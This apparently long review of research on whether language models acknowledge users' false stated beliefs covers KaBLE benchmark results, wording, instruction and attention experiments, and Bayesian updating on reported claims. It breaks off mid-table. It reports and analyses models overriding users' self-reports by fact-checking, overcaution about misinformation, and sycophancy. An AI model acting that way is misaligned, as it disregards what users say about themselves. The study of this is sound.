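GPT-4o acknowledged users' stated beliefs 98.2% of the time when the beliefs were true but only 64.4% of the time when they were false, according to *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth and belief* (Dolan, 2025). The accuracy gap is 33.8 percentage points. At 64.4% accuracy, the model would fail to acknowledge about 178 of 500 false beliefs.

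DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, fell from over 90% on true beliefs to 14.4% on false ones, or about 72 of the 500. Guessing among the three options would have given about 167 correct answers, so R1's errors were not random. A model that always checked p instead of the user's belief (task confusion) would score close to 100% on true beliefs and close to 0% on false ones, and R1's scores were not far from that.

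Models acknowledge false beliefs much more reliably when the believer is someone other than the user. On average, the newer models in the published study correctly confirmed that James or Mary held a false belief 95% of the time, but did so only 62.6% of the time when the believer was "I". The verb and the claim are the same in both cases, so the lower rate for "I" does not come from a general inability to acknowledge that a person believes something false.

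*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), Nature Asia's press release for the published paper, compares models released before GPT-4o (May 2024) with GPT-4o and later models.

| | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in verifying true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in verifying false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Drop when a first-person belief is false | 38.6% | 34.3% |
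| Drop when a third-person belief is false | 15.5% | 1.6% |

According to the press release, newer models were "34.3% less likely" to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one. This probably means percentage points, which would put accuracy on true beliefs at about 97%, given the 62.6% accuracy on false beliefs. If the figure is a relative reduction instead, accuracy on true beliefs would be about 95%, a difference too small to affect the conclusion.

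From one group to the other, the third-person drop shrank by nine-tenths, but the first-person drop shrank by only about one-ninth. Better factual knowledge and better handling of the word "believes" evidently did little to help models acknowledge users' own false beliefs. However, the groups contain different models, and one very low scorer such as R1 can pull down an average. The 15-model averages from 2024 already showed the same contrast, at 54.4% for false first-person beliefs and 80.7% for third-person ones. The leaderboard page still shows these averages and introduces them as part of a study of 24 models, so readers can easily mistake them for the later results.

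Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, is a striking exception to the averages. It confirmed 94.2% of false first-person beliefs, but its accuracy fell to 63.6% when the question became "Do I *really* believe that p?", even though the answer key then also accepted "Undeterminable" as well as "Yes". Dolan says that such drops may show that models rely on superficial patterns. But "really" also changes what the question suggests. Someone who asks "Do I really believe this?" may be inviting the listener to question the belief. That would make "Undeterminable" a sensible answer, but it would hardly justify a "No" from a model whose only evidence about the user is that she says she believes p.

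The scoring may also explain why OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did slightly better on false statements (98.2%) than on true ones (94.4%), whereas GPT-3.5 recognised nearly 90% of true statements and fewer than half of the false ones. Dolan attributes this reversal to changes in training that may have made newer models overcautious about misinformation. Caution would be enough to produce it under KaBLE's rules for direct questions, which count "Undeterminable" as correct for a false statement and wrong for a true one. A model that recognised both kinds equally well but sometimes answered "Undeterminable" would therefore score higher on false statements.

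### What the questions about knowledge can show

"Know" is factive, so "James knows that Mary knows that p" guarantees that p is true. Write $K_J$ for "James knows that" and $K_M$ for "Mary knows that". Then two steps lead from the sentence to p:

$$K_J K_M\,p \;\Rightarrow\; K_M\,p \;\Rightarrow\; p$$

The first step answers "Does Mary know that p?", and the second answers "Is it true that p?". The answer to "Does James know that p?" also depends on whether James, who knows that Mary knows p, concludes that p is true. Logicians often assume that people know everything that follows from what they know, and under this assumption James knows p. But real people miss consequences of what they know, which is presumably why Suzgun and colleagues accept both "Yes" and "Undeterminable".

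Under this rule, a model that always answers "Yes" and one that always answers "Undeterminable" would both get full marks when p is true, so the score can't show whether a model drew the conclusion about James.

In the published study, some models, such as Gemini 2 Flash, did well on nested knowledge and others did badly. Dolan adds that models reasoned inconsistently even when they answered correctly. Sometimes a model argued that the claim must be true because someone knows it, and sometimes it dismissed what the people in the question know as irrelevant and checked the claim itself.

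A model can get full marks by checking only whether the claim is true. If p is that Canberra is the capital of Australia, a model can answer "Is it true that p?" without reading the part about James and Mary. The answer implied by the verb "know" differs from the factual answer only when p is false, and KaBLE has no answer key for those cases. Its accuracy scores therefore can't show whether a model has understood that knowledge requires truth.

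According to Dolan, when the prompt said that somebody knew a false claim, the models' written answers rarely pointed out the contradiction. The models tried to verify the claim or rejected it without commenting on "know". This is suggestive, but the question was only whether the claim was true, and a model that replied "No, Canberra is the capital" had answered it without needing to mention the verb.

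The 15 models in the 2024 preprint verified true statements more accurately after "I know" (92.1%) than without such a cue (85.7%). Suzgun and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely too heavily on surface wording. But a reader who understood "know" would also be more confident in a statement that followed "I know", at least if she trusted the speaker. A better test would use claims that a model can't look up, comparing, for example, "James knows that the side gate is closed" with "James believes that the side gate is closed".

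### Failing to acknowledge and failing to correct

Some of the coverage reversed the main result. At the top of *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*, Scimex wrote that all the models "systematically failed to correct the false belief". The press release directly below describes models that corrected the user *instead of* acknowledging the belief. Scimex also stressed that challenging a patient's false beliefs can be crucial in mental health care, whereas the press release stressed acknowledging them. A developer who relied on the summary might train a model to correct its users more often, which could make it even less likely to acknowledge their false beliefs.

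Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs* made a subtler mistake when introducing the study. It said that models had difficulty distinguishing true beliefs from false ones after "I believe that". The models did distinguish them. They confirmed the true beliefs and rejected many of the false ones, when they should have given the same answer to both. The title could also be read to mean that the models don't notice the error, although the newer models recognised more than 90% of false statements when asked about them directly.

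James Zou, the study's senior researcher, gave an example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*. A user tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks, "What fraction of our brain do I believe is being used?" Zou says the model asks for clarification and explains that the 10% figure is a myth. This is closer to a real conversation than KaBLE's multiple-choice questions, but it is only one example, and the 13 templates don't include this kind of question.

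### Patients, witnesses and students

Few people say "I believe that p" and then ask whether they believe it, but Suzgun and colleagues care about the question because advisers often need to know what a person thinks before they can help. A patient who says "I believe I have cancer" has told her doctor about a fear as well as a possible diagnosis. In court, it matters whether a witness knows something or only believes it. The researchers argue that a therapist has to recognise a client's beliefs, true or not, to respond with empathy. Zou similarly argues that a mathematics tutoring program must recognise what a student has misunderstood before it can correct the misunderstanding.

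A model's knowledge can also be out of date. Suzgun and colleagues observed that models had trouble with statements about new facts, because they relied on old information and did not recognise the user's stated belief. A model could therefore refuse to acknowledge a true belief about last week's news, just as it could refuse to acknowledge a belief in a myth.

The outside experts Science Media Centre Spain consulted largely agreed with this argument. Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School thought that a model should first register the speaker's state of mind and then, if appropriate, check the fact. He added that there is nothing wrong with correcting false information. Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia warned that checking facts by default undermines safe and empathetic use in therapy and legal advice, and he called for developers and the organisations that deploy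 the models to act urgently. The Independent reported that the Stanford researchers also wanted companies to improve the models "urgently" before using them in high-stakes fields.

Pablo Haya of the Autonomous University of Madrid linked the failure to hallucination, the tendency of models to state invented information as fact. He suggested that training models to be more cautious might reduce hallucinations but also make them less useful. Caution is unlikely to help with belief confirmation, because the user has already supplied all the information the model needs, and "Undeterminable" is as wrong as "No". Haya also wrote that all the models systematically fail on false first-person beliefs, which is hard to reconcile with Llama 3.3 70B's score of 94.2%.

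Newer models handled third-person beliefs well but first-person beliefs badly. On this evidence, therapy and tutoring chatbots carry more risk than programs that summarise case files. A summarising program might process a doctor's note saying "the patient believes that his medication is poisoned", whereas the patient himself might tell a therapy chatbot "I believe that my medication is poisoned". Court transcripts fall between the two because they contain "I believe" in the words of a witness who isn't the user, and KaBLE has no template for that.

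### Results since the published study

The 24 models included GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2 Flash and DeepSeek R1. Their developers have since replaced all of these. In August 2026, Nguyen and Salim asked ten open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) the first-person belief question about all 1,000 KaBLE statements. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

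| Model | Accuracy when p is true (%) | Accuracy when p is false (%) | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 97 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 93 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99 | 91 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 85 | 14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41 | 25 | 16 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 96 | 79 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 51 | 35 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 85 | 28 | 57 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92 | 35 | 57 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94 | 33 | 61 |

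Llama 3.3 70B scored 93% on false beliefs, close to the 94.2% in the published study, so its good result wasn't a fluke. Newer models fail too. The Qwen 3.5 family, from 2026, has the three largest gaps. Larger models in a family usually did better, but Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B did far worse than the 27B version, perhaps partly because it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time (the "A3B" in its name). A small gap doesn't always mean a model did well. Llama 3.2 3B has one because it often failed to confirm true beliefs too.

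Nguyen and Salim checked whether the models preferred option (A), which was "Yes" in the original questions. Moving "Yes" to (B) or (C) changed some scores by several points, and changed the scores of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B by more. Every model still did worse on false beliefs than on true ones.

They also asked "Is it true that p?" after the same "I believe that p", which helps show whether a model agrees with everything. Half of the claims were false, so a model that always answered "Yes" would score 50%.

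| Model | "Do I believe that p?" (%) | "Is it true that p?" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.4 | 90.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4 | 81.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 64.7 | 89.6 |

These scores are averages over true and false claims, with 900 questions of each kind. Llama 3.3 70B evidently distinguishes the two questions, since it usually confirms that the user holds a belief and also recognises when the belief is false. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B is about as good at judging the claims, so a lack of factual knowledge can't explain its difficulty with questions about the user's beliefs.

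Nguyen and Salim did not test the large companies' closed models and caution that these may behave differently. No KaBLE scores seem to have appeared for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro or their successors, nor for the openly available DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* describes another test of belief tracking that all four models have taken. On its strictest measure, which requires a model to get every variant of a question right, the best score in 2023 was GPT-4's 12.3. GPT-5.5 now scores 67.4 and the other three score above 60, compared with 87.5 for people. But the belief questions in that test are about what another person believes, and newer models on KaBLE were already answering questions of that kind correctly 95% of the time. The improvement is therefore a poor guide to whether any of these models would acknowledge a false belief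 that a user states in the first person.

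## Why do models fail to confirm false first-person beliefs?

Suppose a user writes "I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Do I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia?" and the model answers "No". The model may be unable to keep track of what the user believes. It may have confused the task and answered whether Sydney is the capital. Or it may have taken the question as a request to check the claim, since people rarely need to ask what they themselves believe.

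An inability to represent false beliefs doesn't explain the known results well. The newer models in the published KaBLE study confirmed 95% of the false beliefs that a prompt attributed to James or Mary, and it's hard to see why changing "James" to "I" would make the same belief harder to represent. Zheng and colleagues found that models, including some from the Qwen 3.5 family, usually object when a speaker asserts a claim and then denies believing it. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) also reports a separation between belief and reality inside models. Models do have trouble inferring beliefs from a story, and in earlier studies that Trott and colleagues review, small changes to the story could make them fail. But KaBLE questions don't require this inference, because the user states the belief outright.

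### Children who check the claim

Three- and four-year-olds make a similar mistake with other people's beliefs. They tend to say that "John thinks that Baltimore is in Virginia" is false, apparently because Baltimore isn't in Virginia. *Pragmatic Enrichment in Language Processing and Development* (Lewis, 2013) compares explanations for this that resemble the ones for models. Some psychologists think that young children can't yet conceive of a false belief. In a task that Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is outside. When the researchers asked where Maxi would look, three-year-olds nearly always chose the green cupboard. Wellman, Cross and Watson's 2001 analysis of 178 studies found that children do worse than chance on such tasks until they are about three years and five months old, and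 better than chance from about four.

Other researchers think the children haven't yet learned the grammar or meaning of sentences with "think". Lewis thinks they understand the sentence but misjudge its purpose. Adults often use "think" parenthetically to talk about the world, so a child who hears "John thinks that Baltimore is in Virginia" may suppose the speaker is making a claim about Baltimore.

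Lewis, Hacquard and Lidz (2017) tested this idea in *"Think" Pragmatically*. Children under four tend to reject "John thinks that giraffes have stripes", but they judged such sentences more accurately when the context emphasised beliefs. Their judgements in a second experiment indicated that they understood the literal meaning of "think". In *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, Westra (2016) likewise argues that children's experience of conversations about belief affects how they interpret the task. In his view, this explains why social and linguistic factors affect when children pass, while young children's limited self-control and other executive abilities cannot.

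Language models may have learned a similar habit from text. Children's early sentences with "think", such as "I think this is a lamb", mostly hedge a claim, and Lewis cites a 1989 finding by Bloom and colleagues that almost all of these sentences have "I" as the subject. If writers also tend to use "I believe" to hedge a claim and "James believes" to describe James, a model may learn to check the claim more often after "I believe". That would explain why models do so much better with James's beliefs than with the user's, which task confusion alone doesn't. The parallel with children isn't exact, though, because children make the mistake with John's beliefs too.

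The question in KaBLE also seems pointless if taken literally, because the user has just answered it. A listener who assumes the user has a reason for asking may take the question to mean "Am I *right* to believe this?" Misjudging the question's purpose is therefore one possible cause of task confusion, and a model that answers "No" for this reason has answered a strange question fairly sensibly. Experiments showing that a model checks whether p is true don't by themselves show why it does so.

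### Eighteen ways to state a belief

Nguyen and Salim also tested whether the failure depends on the verb. They combined the 1,000 KaBLE statements with 18 expressions and asked each of their ten open-weight models the resulting 18,000 questions, such as "I suppose that p. Do I suppose that p?" The correct answer is always "Yes".

| Group | Expressions |
|---|---|
| Positive belief | believe, think, suppose, am certain |
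| Confidence | am confident; am 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% confident |
| Evidential | vaguely remember, was told, read online |
| Negation | don't believe, don't think, don't suppose, seriously doubt |

The accuracy gap, averaged over the models, ranged from +50 points for "vaguely remember" to −14 for "seriously doubt". "Believe", the verb in the original KaBLE questions, was in the middle of the range at +28, and "am certain" was near the top at +49. Only the negation group had gaps near or below zero.

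Small changes in wording can sharply affect accuracy. When the user's stated confidence was anywhere from 0% to 80%, the five largest models scored at least 73% on both true and false claims, and usually above 90%. At "100% confident", their accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points on false claims but changed by less than 5 on true ones. If "largest" refers to total parameters, the five include Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, which confirmed only 33% of false beliefs after "I believe". A model that can confirm false beliefs after "I am 80% confident" can evidently represent what the user thinks. The evidence for this is weaker for the five smaller models. All ten models averaged 57% on false claims after "80% confident", so the smaller five averaged at most about 41%.

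Perhaps a figure such as 80% makes it obvious that the user is describing her state of mind, whereas "I am 100% confident that p" is close to a plain assertion of p. Nguyen and Salim connect the fall to Zhou and colleagues' 2023 finding that expressions of high certainty make models answer factual questions less accurately. But certainty can't explain the whole range, because "vaguely remember" and "am certain" have almost the same gap.

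The answer key is also easier to dispute for some of these expressions than for "believe". Linguists usually count "remember" as factive, so a model could reasonably reply that nobody remembers that Sydney is the capital, because it isn't. Some of the 50-point gap may therefore come from models that understood the verb. With the negated expressions, English speakers can agree with "Do I not believe that p?" by saying "No, you don't", which the key would mark as wrong. "Seriously doubt" avoids this problem because it contains no "not". The printed template could also produce ungrammatical questions, such as "Do I am certain that p?", if the researchers filled it in literally.

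### Is p true, or is the user right?

If task confusion means that the model only checks whether the claim is true, it doesn't predict the reversed gap for "doubt". Suppose the user writes "I seriously doubt that Canberra is the capital" and asks whether she seriously doubts it. The model answers "Yes" because Canberra is the capital, and is marked correct. If the claim is about Sydney, it answers "No" and is marked wrong. Accuracy would therefore be higher for true claims, as it is with "believe".

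The gap reverses if the model judges whether the user is right. It answers "No" to a user who doubts that Canberra is the capital, because that user is wrong, and "Yes" to one who doubts that Sydney is the capital, because that user is right. Nguyen and Salim's definition of fact-checking in the models' reasoning allows for this because it includes checking the claim to decide whether the user's belief is correct.

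| The user's statement | Correct answer | Answer to "Is p true?" | Answer to "Is the user right?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes a true claim | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Believes a false claim | Yes | No | No |
| Doubts a true claim | Yes | Yes | No |
| Doubts a false claim | Yes | No | Yes |

A simple calculation shows how these mistakes would affect the scores. Let $c$ be the share of answers that address "Is p true?" and $d$ the share that address "Is the user right?", and assume that the model always knows whether p is true. The remaining answers address the correct question, and a fraction $r$ of them are "Yes". After "believe",

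$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{true}} = c + d + (1-c-d)\,r, \qquad \text{accuracy}_{\text{false}} = (1-c-d)\,r$$

Accuracy is higher on true claims than on false ones by $c + d$, where $c$ is the share of answers that address "Is p true?" and $d$ is the share that address "Is the user right?" After "doubt", answers to "Is the user right?" are scored as correct for false claims instead of true ones, so the gap becomes $c - d$, which is negative when $d$ is larger than $c$.

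After the four positive belief expressions, the models scored an average of 86.2% on true claims and 48.3% on false ones, a gap of about 38 points. If the models judged every claim correctly, and the gap arose only because they sometimes answered whether the claim was true instead of whether the user believed it, about 38 of every 100 answers would address the wrong question. When the claim is true, all 38 would still be correct, making up more than two-fifths of the 86 correct answers. The estimate is rough because real models sometimes misjudge claims, but it shows why a high score on true beliefs is poor evidence that a model is responding to the user's belief. After "doubt", answering the wrong question gives the correct answer when the claim is false.

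### What the models write before they answer

The models usually wrote out their reasoning before choosing an option. Nguyen and Salim sampled 9,000 of these texts, 25 with true claims and 25 with false ones for each combination of model and expression. They had another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, label the main strategy in each text.

| Strategy | Share of texts (%) | What the model does |
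|---|---|---|
| Factual verification | 42.9 | Checks p to decide whether the user's belief is correct |
| Logical affirmation | 28.6 | Analyses the wording and confirms that the question matches the statement |
| Direct repetition | 16.8 | Notes that the question repeats the statement |
| No reasoning | 9.4 | Answers with little or no explanation |
| Subjectivity deflection | 2.1 | Treats the belief as personal and answers "Undeterminable" |

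On false claims, texts in which the model checked the facts led to the correct answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the other texts. The difference was smaller on true claims, as task confusion predicts, because checking a true claim usually leads to "Yes" anyway. Answers to the wrong question may have been correct as often as 25.1% of the time because the sample includes "seriously doubt" and the other negated expressions, after which a model that checks whether the user is right would correctly answer "Yes" to a false claim.

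Gemma 3 12B clearly mistook the task when the user "supposed" the false claim about Pope Urban III and the First Crusade. It wrote that the question "asks if the statement within it is true", corrected the pope and the religion, and answered "No". Llama 3.1 8B made the same mistake on another question but answered "Yes", reasoning that the prompt had already given the statement as true. The judge labelled Llama's response as direct repetition, so some task confusion also occurs outside the fact-checking category.

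The judge's labels seem good enough for the main comparison. Nguyen and Salim labelled a separate 200 texts by hand and agreed with the judge on 82.5% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.88 for factual verification but only 0.60 for logical affirmation. As they acknowledge, the comparison can't show that fact-checking *causes* the errors. For instance, a glaring falsehood might make a model more likely both to comment on the facts and to answer "No".

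### Telling the models not to check facts

Nguyen and Salim tested for a causal effect by adding one of three instructions to the end of the prompt. In the first, they told the model that its job was not to check facts but to answer "the given question about the user's stated belief". In the second, they told it that it might or might not check facts before answering that question, and in the third, they told it to check them first. The table shows average accuracy over the ten models, in percent. The first two rows average the four positive belief expressions, and each of the other rows covers one expression.

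| Expression | Claim | No instruction | Checking required | Checking optional | Checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive belief | True | 86.2 | 84.4 | 87.1 | 94.5 |
| Positive belief | False | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| vaguely remember | True | 83.2 | 83.2 | 81.6 | 89.1 |
| vaguely remember | False | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| am 80% confident | True | 79.0 | 71.8 | 79.1 | 90.0 |
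| am 80% confident | False | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| seriously doubt | True | 54.4 | 43.6 | 62.6 | 78.1 |
| seriously doubt | False | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

For the positive belief expressions, accuracy on false claims rose by 32 points when the instruction forbade fact-checking and fell by 11 points when the instruction required it. A third instruction, which made fact-checking optional, raised accuracy on false claims by 8.5 points. All three instructions mention the user's stated belief, so the optional version is a rough control for the effect of that reminder. Forbidding fact-checking raised accuracy much more than the optional version did, so fact-checking seems to cause many of the errors.

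The results for "seriously doubt" suggest that the models answer both wrong questions, whether the user is right and whether p is true. If they answered only whether the user was right, requiring fact-checking should have raised accuracy on false claims, since someone who doubts a false claim is right, but that accuracy fell from 69.1% to 61.2%. If they answered only whether p was true, the requirement should have raised accuracy on true claims, but that accuracy fell from 54.4% to 43.6%.

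These results don't settle whether the models misjudge the purpose of the question. The instruction not to fact-check also makes clear that the question is about the user's belief. It could have helped by clarifying this, as a context about beliefs helped the children Lewis and colleagues tested, or it could just have stopped the models from fact-checking by default.

### Could the instruction simply favour "Yes"?

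Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models have the ability to confirm beliefs and that the instruction lets them use it. But "Yes" is always the correct answer, so an instruction that only made models more agreeable would also raise accuracy. When the instruction forbade fact-checking, accuracy rose in all eight rows of the table, including on true claims after "believe" and similar verbs, where fact-checking does little harm. A general push towards "Yes" would also produce this pattern.

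The researchers also ran their check on the order of the options with the instruction in place, again using "believe". The table gives accuracy on false claims when "Yes" is option (A), (B) or (C).

| Model | No instruction: A / B / C (%) | Checking forbidden: A / B / C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93 / 95 / 97 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 79 / 60 / 68 | 97 / 78 / 85 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 33 / 35 / 36 | 96 / 97 / 98 |
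| Qwen 3.5 4B | 28 / 29 / 30 | 90 / 89 / 93 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25 / 36 / 34 | 66 / 75 / 77 |

The order of the options can't explain why the Qwen models improve by about 60 points, or why Llama 3.3 70B stays between 93% and 97% without any instruction while Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B stays between 33% and 36%. However, "Yes" is still the correct answer after it is moved, so the control rules out a preference for a position but not for agreeing.

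A decisive test would need questions whose correct answer is "No", and KaBLE has none. Under the instruction, a model that tracks the user's belief would still answer "No" to them, while one that has merely become agreeable would answer "Yes". Nguyen and Salim suggested a related test, "I believe p. Do I *not* believe p?", but did not run it. They did ask models directly whether false claims were true. Llama 3.3 70B usually rejected these claims even though it confirmed that the user believed them, which is some evidence that it isn't merely being agreeable. But they asked those questions without the instruction, so the results don't show whether agreeableness explains the large improvement in Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B.

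Nobody seems to have published people's answers to these questions. If nearly all adults answered "Yes", the models' fact-checking would look less reasonable. If many answered "No" or asked what the user meant, the test itself would explain part of the apparent failure. There also seem to be no results for closed models with the other expressions or the fact-checking instructions. The study uses only single questions, so it doesn't show whether a model might go back to correcting the user later in a long conversation.

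### Attention to the claim

Nguyen and Salim also looked for signs of fact-checking inside the models. Attention works through many separate units, called heads, in each layer of the network, and each head distributes weights that add up to 1 over the tokens (words or pieces of words) available to it. For every question with a false claim, the researchers took the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer. They added up the weight that each head gave to the two occurrences of the claim, then averaged over all heads and layers:

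$$\text{attention share} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{heads}}\;\sum_{j \in \text{claim}} a_{j}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of heads across all layers and $a_j$ is the weight a head gives to token $j$. In Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, the share averaged 3.8% before correct answers and 7.1% before incorrect ones. In Llama 3.3 70B, the averages were 1.1% and 1.6%. The difference was statistically reliable in all ten models except Llama 3.2 3B, and it remained so in the other nine after the researchers controlled for the length of the claim.

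This correlation has several possible explanations. A model might fail because it attends too closely to the claim, or it might attend more to claims that it recognises as false and reject them for a separate reason. The researchers therefore intervened on the attention itself. A head computes a raw score $s_{ij}$ for how much token $i$ should draw on token $j$, then converts its scores into weights. They changed the scores as follows:

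$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + \alpha \quad \text{if } i \text{ is in the answer and } j \text{ is in the claim}$$

All other scores stay the same. Because the conversion uses exponentials, adding $\alpha$ multiplies the claim's weight, relative to the other tokens, by $e^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = -2$, the multiplier is about 0.135, so a head's weight on the claim would fall from 7% to about 1%. The researchers tried values of −0.5, −1, −2 and −4, chose the best for each model on a small set of questions, and measured its effect on the remaining questions.

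In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of false beliefs that the model confirmed rose from 59% to 71%. The researchers also applied the change to "I believe that p. Is it true that p?", where a general push towards "Yes" would have lowered accuracy on false claims. Accuracy there fell only from 83% to 80%. The experiment with instructions had no comparable check.

Llama 3.1 8B improved by 8.5 points, averaged over true and false claims. This is about six times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. None of the other nine models clearly improved. Qwen 3.5 9B gained about 1 point, Llama 3.2 3B got worse at both kinds of question, and the other seven changed by no more than about 1 point. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B already scored above 97%, so they had little room to improve. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B had much more room but went from 64.7% to 64.4%, even though it showed the largest relative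 difference in attention between correct and incorrect answers. The result for Llama 3.1 8B shows that attention to the claim can contribute to the failure, but one clear gain in ten models is weak evidence that this is the usual cause.

The intervention may also be too limited to stop a model from checking facts. It weakens only the direct connection from the answer to the claim, but by the time the model answers, its representations of the rest of the prompt already contain information about the claim. A model that restates the claim in its reasoning can also draw on that copy, which the intervention doesn't affect. The lack of improvement in most models therefore doesn't show that fact-checking is harmless in them, and the instruction experiment remains the better evidence that it causes errors.

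### When to correct the user

Checking what users say is usually useful. If somebody tells a chatbot "I believe I can take these two medicines together" and asks nothing else, she most likely wants to know whether it's safe, and a reply that only confirmed that she believes it could put her in danger. A model should also correct a false belief when the user is about to act on it, even if she asked about something else.

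Other tasks depend on recording the belief as it is. Suppose a witness asks for help writing down what she believed when she signed a contract. If the model replaces her mistaken belief with the truth, it falsifies her statement. Nguyen and Salim write that in note-taking, recall, brainstorming and emotional support, a model may correct statements that the user wanted it to keep or quote. They also warn that telling a model to stop checking facts could suppress corrections that users need.

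A model that answers "Yes" to "Do I believe that p?" confirms only that the user holds the belief, not that p is true. A developer might still worry that this answer is sycophantic, the term researchers use when a model agrees with users to please them. Refusing to give it is a different mistake from sycophancy, because the model overrides what the user has said about herself.

The conflict between confirming a user's belief and correcting it is sharpest in a multiple-choice test, where the model has to choose one option. In conversation, one reply can do both. Suzgun and colleagues give the example of a user who believes that cracking knuckles causes arthritis and asks whether she believes it. A model could reply, "Yes, you said that you believe it, but cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis."

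Carrasco-Farré, who recommended this order to Science Media Centre Spain, also wants developers to redesign prompts and performance measures around it. The instruction experiment gives his advice some support. When Nguyen and Salim told models to check the facts before answering the question about the user's belief, the models confirmed even fewer false beliefs than they did without instruction. Nobody seems to have tested the reverse order, in which the model first says what the user believes and then checks whether it's true.

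## Does an attributed claim change what the model itself says is true?

When asked whether a user holds a false belief, some models fail to confirm it because they check the facts instead. The opposite error is to repeat someone's claim when asked about the facts. For example, a user might write that, according to an anonymous post, Sydney is the capital of Australia, and then ask what the capital is. A model that answers "Sydney" has adopted a claim that the user only reported.

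A report is evidence, so a model isn't always wrong to change its answer because of one. Someone who doesn't know whether a shop is open should usually believe the shopkeeper. To tell whether a model has been misled, we need to know how much the report should change its answer.

### When a report is a good reason to change an answer

Bayes' rule gives the answer if we can put numbers on the source. Let p be the claim that the shop is shut today, and R the event that a source reports p. Then

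$$P(p \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid p)\,P(p)}{P(R \mid p)\,P(p) + P(R \mid \neg p)\,P(\neg p)}$$

Suppose the shop is shut on one day in five, so the probability of p before any report is 20%. The shopkeeper says "the shop is shut" on 95% of the days when it is shut and, by mistake, on 5% of the days when it is open. An anonymous account posts the same claim on 50% of the days when the shop is shut and on 40% of the days when it is open. A novelist who has never seen the shop writes a scene in which it is shut, and would have written the same scene either way.

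| Source | Chance of the report if p is true | Chance of the report if p is false | Ratio | Probability of p after the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | 95% | 5% | 19 | 83% |
| Anonymous account | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 24% |
| Novelist | 10% | 10% | 1 | 20% |

Multiplying the odds of p by the ratio gives the odds after the report. The odds start at 1 to 4, or 0.25, a probability of 20%. The shopkeeper's report raises them to 4.75, or 83%, while the anonymous post raises them only to about 0.31, or 24%. A model that moves from 20% to 83% on the shopkeeper's word has updated correctly. If it moves to 83% because of the anonymous post, nearly all of that change is leakage, meaning change beyond what the report justifies as evidence.

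How much a report should matter also depends on the probability the model already assigns to p. If that is one in ten thousand, even the shopkeeper's report raises it only to about 0.2%. The model should therefore still treat well-known facts as true after most reports to the contrary. Repetition should matter only if it adds evidence. A second anonymous account that independently reached the same view would raise the probability from 24% to 28%, but a repeat of the first account's message would not change it.

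Nobody knows the right ratios for most real sources, so Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, use the model's own estimates. They prompt it for the probability of an outcome, the probability of a piece of evidence if the outcome occurs, and the probability of that evidence if it does not. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability the model should give for the outcome after receiving the evidence, and compare this with the probability it does give. The method works for questions without an agreed answer, such as whether an action is morally acceptable, but it tests only consistency. A model that rated the anonymous account as highly as the shopkeeper could pass even if it accepted every rumour as true.

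### A false claim against an answer the model already knows

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues found an early sign that expressions of high certainty affect a model's accuracy as well as its tone. More recent experiments put a specific false answer in the prompt and vary the source it is attributed to.

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested this on Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. They used only questions that the model answered correctly when nothing in the prompt contradicted the correct answer. Before each question, they stated a false answer either on its own, after "According to Encyclopedia Britannica" or after "According to an anonymous Reddit post". For instance, they attributed to Britannica the claim that Fiat made the Infiniti QX, a Nissan car, then asked who made it. As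 a control, they mentioned the false answer without presenting it as the answer, as in "Ankara is a city" before a question about the capital of Afghanistan.

The models reasoned in writing before they answered, and the researchers measured how strongly each candidate answer was present in the models' activations during this reasoning. They copied the activations from one point in the reasoning into a separate run of the same model, where they replaced the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Nissan, they counted Nissan as present at that point. An answer's dominance $D$ is the share of points, across positions in the text and layers of the network, at which it is present. The researchers then took the difference:

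$$D(\text{true answer}) - D(\text{false answer})$$

A positive value means the true answer dominates, and a negative value means the false one does. The table gives each model's median over 300 questions.

| What comes before the question | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
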